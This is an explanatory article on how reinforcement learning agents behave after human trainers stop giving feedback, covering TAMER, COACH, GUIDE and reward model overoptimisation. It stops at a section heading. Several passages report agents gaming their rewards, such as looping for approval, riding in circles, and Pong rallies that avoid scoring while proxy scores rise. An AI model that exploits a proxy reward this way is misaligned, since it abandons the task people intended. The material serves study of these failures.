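# How learning agents act on their own after human-guided training

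## What does it mean for an agent to act on its own after people have trained it?

A learning agent is a computer program, sometimes with a robot body, that acts in an environment and changes its behaviour as it gains experience. In human-guided training, people supply part of that experience. They score the agent's behaviour, compare its attempts, show it what to do, or take over when it goes wrong. The guidance phase lasts until people stop doing this, and the post-guidance phase is everything after that. Game-playing programs, robots and language-model agents (programs in which a model that reads and writes text also takes actions, such as running code) all go through some version of these phases. People call all three "autonomous" afterwards, but they don't always mean the same thing by the word.

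The running example is a small video game from the experiments for *GUIDE* (2024), a method by Zhang, Ji and colleagues for training agents with live human ratings. A seeker chases a hider around a maze. The seeker sees the maze from above, but only the parts it has already explored, beginning with a square patch around its starting point. At each step it picks a place to go next, and a simple route-planning program moves it there. The hider follows a fixed rule: it avoids obstacles, bounces off walls, and moves away whenever the seeker comes within a certain distance. A round lasts at most 15 seconds. For ten minutes, a person with no special training watched the seeker and slid a mouse cursor along a scale to rate how well it was doing. Then the person stopped, and training continued for another ten minutes with a neural network supplying the ratings.

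### Policy, reward and belief

The seeker is the agent, and the maze and the hider make up its environment. The seeker's policy is the rule, here a neural network, that turns what it observes into an action. A reward is a number that scores a single step. The seeker gets +10 for catching the hider and −1 for every step. These points are an environment reward because they come from the game. The trainer's ratings are evaluative feedback, which GUIDE adds to the environment reward at each step.

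The return is the total reward from some moment onwards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field that trains agents by reward, writes it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 1 and counting only the game's points, a catch on the fifth step gives a return of 10 − 5 = 5, and a catch on the twelfth gives −2. A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, and at γ = 0 only the next reward counts. The value of a situation is the average return from it under a given policy, and training is a search for a policy with high value. If the seeker starts from some corner and catches the hider on the fourth step half the time and on the tenth step the other half, the value of that corner is (6 + 0)/2 = 3.

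If the seeker could see the whole maze, the game would be a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities T(s | s′, a), which give the chance of reaching state s after taking action a in state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. For this to hold in the maze, the state must include the hider's heading as well as its position, since where a hider that bounces off walls goes next depends on both.

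The seeker doesn't see the true state s, though. It gets an observation o with probability O(o | s). Adding observations turns the MDP into a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Murphy points out that one view, of a door for example, can fit many locations, each of which may require a different action. An agent that reacts only to its current view will treat them all alike.

The standard remedy is for the agent to carry a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and to revise it after every step. *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) writes out the revision, an application of Bayes' rule, in full:

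$$b_t(s)=\frac{O(o_t\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s\mid s',a_t)\,b_{t-1}(s')}{\sum_{s}O(o_t\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s\mid s',a_t)\,b_{t-1}(s')}$$

The inner sum updates the old belief to account for how the state may have changed since. The factor O(o | s) then gives more weight to states that fit the new observation, and the denominator rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.

Suppose that the hider can be only in a left or a right alcove, and that the seeker initially assigns probability 0.7 to the left and 0.3 to the right. Between steps, the hider stays put with probability 0.8 and moves to the other alcove with probability 0.2. The seeker looks into the left alcove and sees nothing, but a wall blocks part of the view, so it would miss a hider there a quarter of the time.

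- Movement: left becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and right becomes 0.38.
- Evidence: an empty view has probability 0.25 if the hider is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. The products are 0.155 and 0.38.
- Rescaling: 0.155 / 0.535 ≈ 0.29 for the left, and 0.71 for the right.

A second empty look at the left alcove lowers the probability that the hider is there to 0.13. If the seeker instead turns away after the first look and learns nothing new, the probability rises to 0.37 after one step and 0.42 after two, because the hider may have moved. Walls stay where they were seen, so an accumulated map like the seeker's in GUIDE remains reliable for them, but it may be out of date about hiders.

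*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) describes the belief as sufficient to summarise everything the agent has observed, so an agent with the right belief could discard its history. But computing that belief requires the correct T and O, which a learning agent usually lacks, and even with them Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable" in general. Trained agents mostly use a neural network that takes in recent observations or carries some memory forward, with no guarantee that it keeps the information the agent needs.

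### What each kind of guidance tells the agent

Most work on training agents for games and robots uses one or more of four kinds of human guidance. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) formally defines each kind in terms of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.

A rating assigns a number, from 1 to 10 in the experiments, to a trajectory or part of one. The agent learns from the rating how good its behaviour was, but not what would have been better. A comparison records which of two pieces of behaviour is better, or that they are equal. It doesn't show how much better the preferred one is, or whether it is good at all.

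A demonstration is a trajectory that an expert produces independently of anything the agent has done. It gives the agent actions to copy, but only for the situations the expert reached. A correction starts from the agent's own flawed behaviour and improves it, so it shows where that particular agent goes wrong. Metz and colleagues treat comparisons as the relative version of ratings, and corrections as the relative version of demonstrations.

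The four also require different things of the trainer. Someone who could never steer the seeker well can still tell a sensible search from a silly one, which is why the GUIDE experiments could use 50 untrained adults. Demonstrations need a person who can do the task, or at least control the agent, but they are harder to misread than ratings. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, notes that researchers have proposed several interpretations of evaluative feedback, each leading to a different learning method. GUIDE treats a high rating as a reward for the step, while COACH, an earlier method, treats it as a measure of how much better the action was than the policy's usual behaviour. Under COACH's interpretation, a decent move should earn less praise as the seeker improves, but under GUIDE's it shouldn't. A trainer who doesn't know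 either method may rate in either way, or drift between them.

### Three things that "after training" can mean

Once the ten minutes are over and the trainer has gone home, the agent's behavior depends on whether anything still changes its policy, and on what changes it.

After training, an agent's policy may be frozen, meaning that the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns observations into actions, no longer change. This is the cleanest case to test, but the agent's behaviour can still change if other parts of the system do. In one condition of the robot experiments in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), the policy stayed frozen through 100 trials while the system's memory kept adapting. On one task, this system succeeded in 61% of those trials but in only 6% of later tests, which used the saved memory and new starting positions.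 The new positions may explain part of the drop, but performance had already become poor before the trials ended.

The policy may instead keep learning from a reward model, a network trained to predict the human's feedback. GUIDE does this in its second ten minutes. No person is present, but predictions of that person's feedback, including any errors, still shape every update.

Finally, the policy may keep learning from how its tasks turn out. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for self-improving AI, distinguishes feedback that people steer from feedback that comes from the environment, such as the result of running a program, a test, or a rule-based check. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of robots that learns this way. The robots run the current policy and store what happened, a central learner retrains the policy on a mixture of old and new data, and the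 fleet receives the update. People can still step in during a run, and their interventions are stored with the other data.

The second and third of these often mix, as when the reward is the sum of a game score and predicted ratings. On a real robot, the outcome is rarely available directly. A person, a hand-written check, or another learned model has to decide, for example, whether a grasp held.

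Whether an agent keeps learning does not determine how independent it is. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that learn from their own experience, distinguishes who makes a decision from whether experience changes it. A frozen policy, which no longer learns, can run all night with nobody present, while a policy that learns from every attempt may still have people putting the objects back.

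### The work that people may go on doing

In *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, Taylor (2023) argues that the usual picture of an agent learning alone in its environment leaves out most of the people involved. People choose the problem, define the actions and the reward, decide when the policy is ready for use, and maintain the system afterwards. Luo and colleagues have since described systems in which a language model rewrites the code that computes the reward, though a person still picks the task.

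The table lists seven jobs that may remain after the guidance phase, with the maze game beside a robot in use.

| Job | Hide-and-seek seeker | Robot in use | What software can take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Researchers chose +10 for a catch and −1 per step | An owner or engineer picks the task and what counts as success | Writing reward code, but seldom choosing the task |
| Showing actions | Nobody did; trainers only gave ratings | People demonstrate, or take the controls after a mistake | Practice on the robot's own attempts |
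| Judging outcomes | The game registers a catch; a network predicts ratings | People label attempts as successes or failures | Success detectors, tests, learned reward models |
| Resetting | Software starts the next round | Someone puts objects back or frees a stuck arm | A separate policy that restores the scene |
| Monitoring | Little to damage | A supervisor watches and can stop the robot | Monitors that flag likely failures |
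| Answering requests for help | The seeker has no way to ask | An operator takes over in an unfamiliar situation | Deciding when to ask; sometimes a stronger policy can answer |
| Updating the system | Researchers decide how long training runs | Engineers choose which new version to install | A gate that accepts a version only if it tests better |

A single word or number describes this list poorly. One common measure is how often a person must step in. Singh (2026), in *What Makes a Robot Truly Autonomous?*, reports a scale from farm robotics. At the lowest level, a supervisor stays within sight of the machine, and at higher levels the time between visits grows to an hour, eight hours, and then three days. This helps a farmer plan the working day, but it counts only time spent at the machine and may miss human work that has moved elsewhere.

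Luo and colleagues point out that human takeovers can become less frequent while overall oversight increases. For example, a warehouse robot's operator might take the controls twice a day instead of twenty times, while the company has hired four people to label the day's recordings and check each new version before release. The robot then needs less direct control but more labeling and checking. They conclude that anyone claiming autonomy should state which decisions became reliably automated and where supervision moved. They also want the different human roles recorded separately, because otherwise a single takeover can count as a safety measure, as training data and as evidence about autonomy all at once. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends a similar separation between human involvement in keeping the robot safe and in deciding which updates it keeps.

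Stating autonomy job by job also makes other people's claims easier to interpret. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports learning on fleets of up to 96 robots "without additional expert action supervision". That phrase covers only the "showing actions" row of the table, not resets or monitoring.

Autonomy can be judged one job at a time. A seeker that chooses all its own destinations is autonomous in choosing destinations, even though researchers wrote the scoring rule and a planner drives it there. One could object that by Taylor's standard no machine will ever count as autonomous, since people are always involved somewhere, but that would be a reason to drop the word only if autonomy were all or nothing.

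### Four sources of unpredictability

In Duke Pratt School of Engineering's announcement of GUIDE, *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (2024), Boyuan Chen, who directs the lab behind the method, says that it paves the way for AI "capable of functioning autonomously in dynamic and unpredictable environments". This is more a hope than a finding. "Unpredictable" can mean at least four things, and an agent that copes with one may be unable to handle another.

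Chance is the simplest source of uncertainty. The same action in the same state can lead to different results, for example when a wheel slips, and a sensor can give different readings of the same scene. Murphy's general model has one noise term for the results of actions and another for sensor readings. An agent can't predict how the next wheel slip will go by observing more, so the best it can do is choose actions that work well on average and react quickly when they don't.

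Hidden facts are already settled, but the agent can't see them. Examples are the layout of the unexplored half of the maze and the weight of a closed box. The agent can learn such facts by investigating, so a good policy will sometimes use a step to do that. Hidden facts can also stay fixed for a whole round and differ in the next, as when a video game generates a new level each time. An agent may then have to work out which version it is in from what it encounters.

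Other agents respond to what the agent does. The hider runs when the seeker gets close, so the seeker's approach partly affects where the hider will be. As long as the hider follows a fixed rule, the seeker can learn that rule as part of how the maze works. If the hider were also learning, its behavior would keep changing, and falling for a trick once might teach it to avoid that trick later.

Some conditions also change over time for reasons other than people's responses. Luo and colleagues list the usual changes for robots: grippers wear, calibration drifts, and objects move. Such changes especially harm a frozen policy, because the experience it was trained on slowly stops matching the world it acts in. A mild drift may need only an adjustment, but Taylor suggests that one might want to retrain the agent from scratch after a large change in how the system behaves.

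Mathematically, all of these cases can be treated as one large POMDP, with some randomness and many hidden facts, if the state includes the gripper's wear and the opponent's current strategy. This doesn't make training any easier, because the agent still needs experience with worn grippers and with opponents that change strategy. The hider in the GUIDE game used the same kind of rule throughout, so the seeker had to deal with hidden ground and a moving opponent, but not one that learned.

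## How can a trainer's feedback go on guiding an agent after the trainer has left?

After the trainer leaves, a designer can fit a model to the recorded ratings and use its predictions in place of new ratings, as GUIDE does in its second ten minutes. This idea predates GUIDE, and early experiments with small games and a keyboard showed most of what can go wrong with it.

### Fitting a model of the trainer

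Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, which stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". A TAMER agent ignores any environment reward and learns only from ratings, which the trainer gives by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent fits a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the rating for action a in state s. At every time step it goes through the same cycle:

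1. It adds up the ratings that have arrived since the last step. If there are none, it leaves the model alone, because a silent trainer may be distracted, satisfied or gone.
2. It subtracts the model's prediction from the actual rating and adjusts the model's weights to shrink that error.
3. It reads the new state, predicts a rating for every available action, and takes the action with the highest prediction.

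The update has to allow for human reaction time. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece a second, so trainers could easily rate each placement. This was harder in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one. The agent took a new action about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a person pressed a key, the car was already doing something else.

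TAMER splits each rating among recent actions according to how likely the trainer was reacting to each. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's reaction delay was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses a key just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier. The step before it covers the period from 0.15 to 0.3 seconds before the key press, which contains a quarter of the possible delays, so it gets 25%. The two steps before that get 37.5% each.

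A TAMER agent uses a discount factor of 0, so it considers only the predicted rating of its next action and doesn't plan ahead. This is reasonable if the trainer has already considered where each action leads. In chess, the environment reward arrives at the end of the game, and a learner has to work out which of its moves led to it. A teacher who has thought about where a move leads can frown as soon as the learner makes it.

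Nine people trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game, while the programs in Knox and Stone's comparison, which learned from the game's score, cleared between 0 and 5 at that stage. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. From the sixth game on, most agents played without feedback, with a fixed model and policy. Their scores still varied, and one agent cleared 809 lines in a single game, but Knox and Stone attributed this variation to the randomness of Tetris.

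A fixed model can keep an agent at the level it has reached, but it won't take the agent much further. Some of the other Tetris programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game after thousands of games of practice. The TAMER agents couldn't improve this way because they couldn't learn from the score. They also relied on the trainer to make them explore, by disapproving of an action until the model predicted a higher rating for another. Once the trainer leaves, the agent keeps making the same choices.

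Deep TAMER (2018) replaced the original TAMER's simple model with a deep neural network so that the agent could learn from screen images. After 15 minutes of feedback, the agent played the Atari game Bowling better than people do, so an agent trained on feedback isn't limited to its trainer's skill.

### Eight ways to add an environment reward

If the task also supplies a score, an agent could use the trainer's ratings to get started and the score to improve. Knox and Stone (2010) compared eight ways of doing this in Mountain Car in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. They used two fixed models learned from trainers' ratings in sessions that had already ended, one from the best of 19 trainers and one from a trainer near the middle of the group.

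They then gave each model to SARSA(λ), an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. After each step, SARSA(λ) moves Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus its estimate of the return that follows. The car received a reward of −1 for every step until it reached the top. Each run lasted 500 attempts, and each condition had at least 30 runs.

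The table compares total reward over a run with that of SARSA(λ) alone.

| Use of the rating model Ĥ | Does its influence fade? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add Ĥ to the environment reward | Yes | Better |
| Give Ĥ to the learner as an extra input | No | Worse |
| Start Q at a multiple of Ĥ | Only as Q changes | Small, inconsistent gain |
| Add Ĥ to Q for both choosing and updating | No | Better |
| Offer an extra action, "do what Ĥ prefers" | No | Better with the best trainer's model, much worse with the typical one |
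| Add Ĥ to Q only when choosing an action | Yes | Best |
| Let Ĥ choose the action some of the time | Yes | Second best |
| Turn Ĥ into a bonus for reaching better states | No | Little effect |

In the methods with fading, the influence of Ĥ fell by 2% after every attempt, which halves it in 34 attempts and leaves about 13% after 100. Fading matters because the environment reward defines the task, while the ratings are a person's opinion about how to do it. If some of the ratings are wrong and their influence never fades, the agent may never find a better policy.

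The ratings did more than save time, since almost all the combinations that had ended ahead of SARSA(λ) were still ahead when Knox and Stone gave it 1,000 attempts instead of 500. With the best trainer's model, though, only the top two methods earned more reward over the whole run than following that model from the start.

The learner's starting Q values also mattered. SARSA(λ) alone did best when they were all 0, which is optimistic in a task where all rewards are negative. Almost all the combinations did better when Q started near −120, roughly the return of a decent policy. Values that start at 0 can only fall, and they fall first for the actions the agent takes. An agent that follows the trainer's advice therefore lowers its estimates of the advised actions, while untried actions stay at 0 and look better.

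The researchers used one task and reported each method at its best setting. Knox and Stone (2011), in *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, addressed both weaknesses by testing the four successful methods over a range of settings and adding Cart Pole, a task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The two methods that affect only the choice of action again performed best. These are action biasing, which adds Ĥ to Q when the agent chooses an action, and control sharing, which lets Ĥ choose some of the actions. Reward shaping, which adds Ĥ to the reward, made no significant difference in Cart Pole even at its best setting. One of the researchers supplied the ratings for Cart Pole, so the result may not hold for ordinary users.

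That ranking counted against most earlier proposals for combining human ratings with a score. They had used reward shaping, perhaps because it seems natural to treat a person's approval as one more kind of reward. Reward shaping steers the agent only indirectly, by changing the values it learns, while action biasing changes what the agent does and lets it learn accurate values from the results.

### A collapse after the trainers stopped

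*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car* (Knox, Setapen and Stone, 2011) compared reward shaping and action biasing in a setting closer to real use. Two of the researchers acted as trainers. They started giving feedback before the first attempt, after 20 attempts or after 60, and stopped ten attempts later. The agent then continued alone until it had made 500 attempts. There were 120 training sessions across both methods and all starting points.

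The software gave more weight to Ĥ, its learned model of the trainer's feedback, in states similar to those where the trainer had recently given feedback, and reduced that weight over time. About a tenth of the weight remained after 100 attempts without feedback.

Reward shaping and action biasing both helped at first. With reward shaping, performance fell sharply within 50 attempts of the end of training and took about 100 more attempts to recover. Action biasing caused no such drop, and its agents beat SARSA(λ) alone at all three starting times. Anyone who stopped testing when training ended would have judged both methods successful.

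The way SARSA(λ) learns may explain the delay. Every update uses the algorithm's own estimates of later value, so if Ĥ is part of the reward, predicted ratings from further and further ahead gradually accumulate in Q. The agent starts by doing what the trainer approved of, but later tries to maximise total predicted approval over time, which may require quite different behaviour. Action biasing doesn't accumulate ratings because it uses Ĥ only to choose actions.

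### Why approval can lead to endless loops

People tend to give agents more positive than negative feedback. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, checked the records of 46 people who had trained agents on Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five had given more positive feedback in total, and the other had given equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave feedback that was positive on balance even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines a game.

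For an agent that adds up future ratings, this generosity makes finishing the task unattractive. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.99 and that some circular route earns an average rating of 0.5 per step. Circling forever is worth

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}0.99^t\times 0.5=\frac{0.5}{1-0.99}=50.$$

Now suppose that a direct path to the goal takes ten steps, that the trainer rates every one of them 1, and that the task then ends. That path is worth

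$$\sum_{t=0}^{9}0.99^t=\frac{1-0.99^{10}}{1-0.99}\approx 9.6.$$

The trainer rates each step on the direct path twice as high as each step around the loop, yet the loop is worth five times as much in total. The trainer would have to rate the path's final step about 45 to make the two equal. Lowering the discount factor works better. The two are equal at a discount factor of about 0.93, and at 0.9 the path is worth about 6.5 and the loop 5. At 0, which TAMER uses, the agent compares only the ratings for the immediate step, which are 1 on the path and 0.5 on the loop.

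Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, named this the "positive circuits" problem. For the 2014 paper, they took fixed models of 19 Mountain Car trainers' ratings and had a reinforcement learner maximise each model's predictions over 4,000 attempts. With a discount factor of 1, the agents performed well for a while, but all 19 models eventually led to the worst possible performance. With a factor of 0.99, 18 of them did. At higher discount factors, the agents earned more predicted approval but did the task less well.

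Those 19 people had trained agents that considered only the next rating, and they might have rated one that also considered later ratings differently. Knox and Stone tested this with online workers who trained a simulated robot to cross a maze of 30 squares. Each robot used the same discount factor during training as afterwards. The trainers did adapt, and with discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more negative than positive feedback. But for 35 of the 42 trainers, the model fitted to their ratings still contained at least one loop with a positive total.

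One remedy is to let the task continue after the agent reaches the goal. In a second version of the maze task, a robot that reached the goal reappeared at the start, and ratings from its next trip counted towards the value of reaching the goal. In the arithmetic above, repeating the ten-step path forever is worth 100, which is more than 50. Success rates were then about the same for every discount factor below 1.

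Robots trained to look further ahead were better at finding a new route once the trainer had gone. Knox and Stone tested robots that had learned a route by placing an obstacle on it, two squares before the goal. Of the 19 trained with a discount factor of 0.99, nine found another way to the goal, compared with one of 14 at 0.9 and none at 0.7 or 0. A robot that considers only the next rating has learned which moves the trainer liked, and those moves no longer lead to the goal. A robot that looks ahead may also have learned that the goal is a good place to be.

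This success depended on the maze being small. The robot had a correct model of where each move led, and it recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per step. When the researchers used a method that mostly updates squares near the robot, which is better suited to large tasks, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. Positive ratings made familiar squares look better than squares the robot had never visited, so it stayed near the familiar ones.

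### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

The same fault can occur without human ratings. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give an example in which a simulated bicycle loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can go back and forth indefinitely, earning 1 point per round trip. With no discounting, the total eventually exceeds any finite reward at the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported a real case in 1998. Their simulated bicycle rode in circles because they had rewarded it for heading towards the goal but not punished it for heading away.

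Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential. For a move from s to s′ the bonus is

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

In the bicycle example, if the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal and there is no discounting, a step forward earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back earns −1 − 3 = −4. The round trip totals −2, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

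The same cancellation occurs on any route. Over n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each state in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain. If γ = 1 and the route returns to its starting point, the total is zero. If γ is below 1 and the agent goes on forever, the remaining γⁿ term shrinks to zero and the total becomes −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy loses the same amount from a given starting state, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of fixed bonus can guarantee this without knowledge of how the environment works.

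A good potential still speeds up learning, because the agent finds out after every step whether it has made progress. The ideal Φ is the true value of each state. Nobody knows that in advance, but a rough estimate can help. Klassen notes that the original experiments used a grid where moves went the intended way 80% of the time, and set Φ to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

The last row of the table above shows an attempt to use a rating model as a potential. Φ(s) was the highest rating that Ĥ predicted for any action in state s, and the bonus had almost no effect. Knox and Stone suggest that people's ratings mainly compare the actions available in a state and contain little information about whether the state itself is good to be in. Converting the ratings into a potential removes the loops, but it also removes most of what the trainer communicated.

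Alternatively, an agent can store a trainer's advice and follow it less and less often, until it relies only on what it has learned for itself. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) studied such agents in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that a live trainer's extra rewards are temporary, since the person has to be there to repeat them and will eventually stop. Software that repeats the rewards automatically removes that safeguard. Stored advice can also be wrong, and finding the errors would require a full solution to the task, which would make a learning agent unnecessary. Even with the advice phased out, the agents needed fewer interactions with the trainer than agents that used each piece of advice once.

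### Ratings that depend on what the agent was doing

The discussion so far has treated a rating as a fact about an action in a situation. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this assumption with online participants who trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain squares. The researchers scripted the dog to behave badly, fairly well or perfectly for two rounds, depending on the group. In the third round, every group saw the same fairly good route, and the researchers compared the groups' ratings of its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

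People praised or criticised the same step in the same place depending on what the dog had done before. Those who had watched the dog behave badly gave the step 9.8 on average. Those who had seen the fairly good route all along gave it −18.3, and those who had seen perfect behaviour gave it −10.8.

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH in response. As a formula, its comparison of an action with the policy's usual behaviour is the action's value minus the state's value, a difference called the advantage:

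$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s).$$

After a rating f, the algorithm changes the policy's weights θ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(s,a)}{\pi_\theta(s,a)}.$$

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and its gradient ∇π is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. A positive rating moves the weights in that direction, and a negative rating moves them in the opposite direction. The learning rate α sets the size of the change. Dividing by π compensates for the agent getting more ratings for the actions it takes more often. If the ratings are advantages, this procedure converges to a policy that no small change would improve.

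Advantages go out of date as the agent learns. Suppose an agent at a junction can take a bad turn worth 0, a fair one worth 5 or a good one worth 10. Early on, it nearly always takes the bad turn, so its average is about 0 and the fair turn has an advantage of about +5. Later, it nearly always takes the good turn, so its average is about 10. The fair turn's advantage is then about −5, and the good turn's is about 0 because it is no better than usual.

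All of these ratings were right when the trainer gave them. But a model that stores them as permanent facts may hold +5 for the fair turn, which the agent stopped taking long ago, and about 0 for the good turn, which it has taken hundreds of times since. An agent that chooses the action with the highest predicted rating will go back to the fair turn. Under COACH, a rating of 0 leaves the agent's policy unchanged.

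MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of unlearning on a real robot. They used TAMER to train it, giving many quick rewards to teach it to stay still whenever it saw a ball. They also taught it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it one more reward for staying, and it drove forward. The single reward was weaker than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the model's predicted reward for staying below that for driving.

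The dog experiment doesn't fully support the advantage interpretation. A dog that has taken the fairly good route every time is doing no better or worse than usual when it takes it again, so the advantage of its first step is 0, but people rated that step −18.3. They seem to have compared the dog's behaviour with the route they wanted as well as with its past behaviour. The safer conclusion is that ratings depend on the agent's recent behaviour but don't exactly follow any one formula.

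COACH keeps no model of the trainer, so it can't follow outdated ratings. But after the trainer leaves, the feedback f is always 0, so the policy stops changing. The agent can improve further only by learning from something else, such as an environment reward, which MacGlashan and colleagues thought would be straightforward to add.

### When the policy moves away from what people rated

Even if ratings never went out of date, they would cover only the behaviour that the trainer saw. As the agent learns, it reaches new situations, where the rating model has to extrapolate. Because the agent looks for behaviour with high predicted ratings, and some of the highest predictions will be overestimates, it encounters these errors more often than it would by chance.

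*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration. In its method, people choose between pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, a reward model is trained to predict their choices, and the agent is trained on the model's predictions. People normally keep comparing new clips as the agent improves. In one test, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, and the agents did poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Training on only the early clips had apparently produced a reward model that penalised missing the ball but didn't reward winning.

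In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models. Using people would have required an enormous number of labels, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

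They described how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the new policy and the original one. KL divergence measures how differently two policies distribute their probabilities, and it is 0 if they are identical. For best-of-n sampling, in which the system generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d).$$

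For reinforcement learning, it followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

In both formulas, α describes how much the policy gains at first from following the proxy, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. (This α is unrelated to the learning rate in COACH.) With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain in the best-of-n formula peaks at d = 2, where it is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. It is back to zero at d = 4, and beyond that the policy is worse than the original. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain always falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Larger proxies and more training labels improved the curves but did not eliminate the decline.

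Once the trainer has left, the designer can see only the proxy score, which keeps rising after the true, or "gold", score has started to fall. One precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from where it started. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty of this kind, called a KL penalty, had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. It limited the damage but didn't give a better gold score at a given distance from the starting policy.

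Another precaution is to train several reward models and distrust high scores when the models disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that using the lowest score any model gave an answer, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning also required a small KL penalty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the models sometimes made the same mistakes. If nobody ever rated a certain kind of behaviour, several models trained on the same ratings may all be wrong about it in the same way.

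Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what happens when people return to give more feedback. In each of several rounds, they obtained new labels for the latest policy's answers, retrained the reward model and optimised the policy again. Overoptimisation tended to decrease over the rounds as the reward models came closer to the true preferences, but each round brought a smaller improvement. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, as policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. New labels can therefore repair the reward model without fully repairing the policy, which is a risk for anyone who plans to leave an agent alone and correct it later.

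Methods for limiting how far a policy moves from the original have also improved. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) argues that the usual KL penalty, which compares how the new and original policies choose actions, should instead compare how often they end up in each situation, because a small difference in actions can become a large difference in outcomes. For example, a robot with a 1% chance per step of taking a turn that its predecessor never took has a 63% chance of taking it within 100 steps. The paper's theory and experiments favour penalising the difference in situations visited using the χ² divergence, which reacts more strongly than KL when the new policy often visits situations that the original rarely reached.

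A penalty for moving away from the behaviour that people rated keeps the agent where the trainer's ratings are still informative, but also limits how much it can improve. The right strength for the penalty depends on how accurate the reward model is outside that behaviour, which a designer can't determine from the old ratings alone.

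## What happened when the trainers left in the GUIDE experiments?

In GUIDE, Zhang and colleagues tested a learned stand-in for the trainer with 50 adults who knew nothing about the games or the algorithm. Most earlier experiments with live ratings had used fewer than ten trainers, often including the method's designers. The agents these adults trained did better in two maze games than agents that learned only from the game's points. It is harder to tell how much the stand-in contributed after the trainers left.

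### From a cursor to a reward

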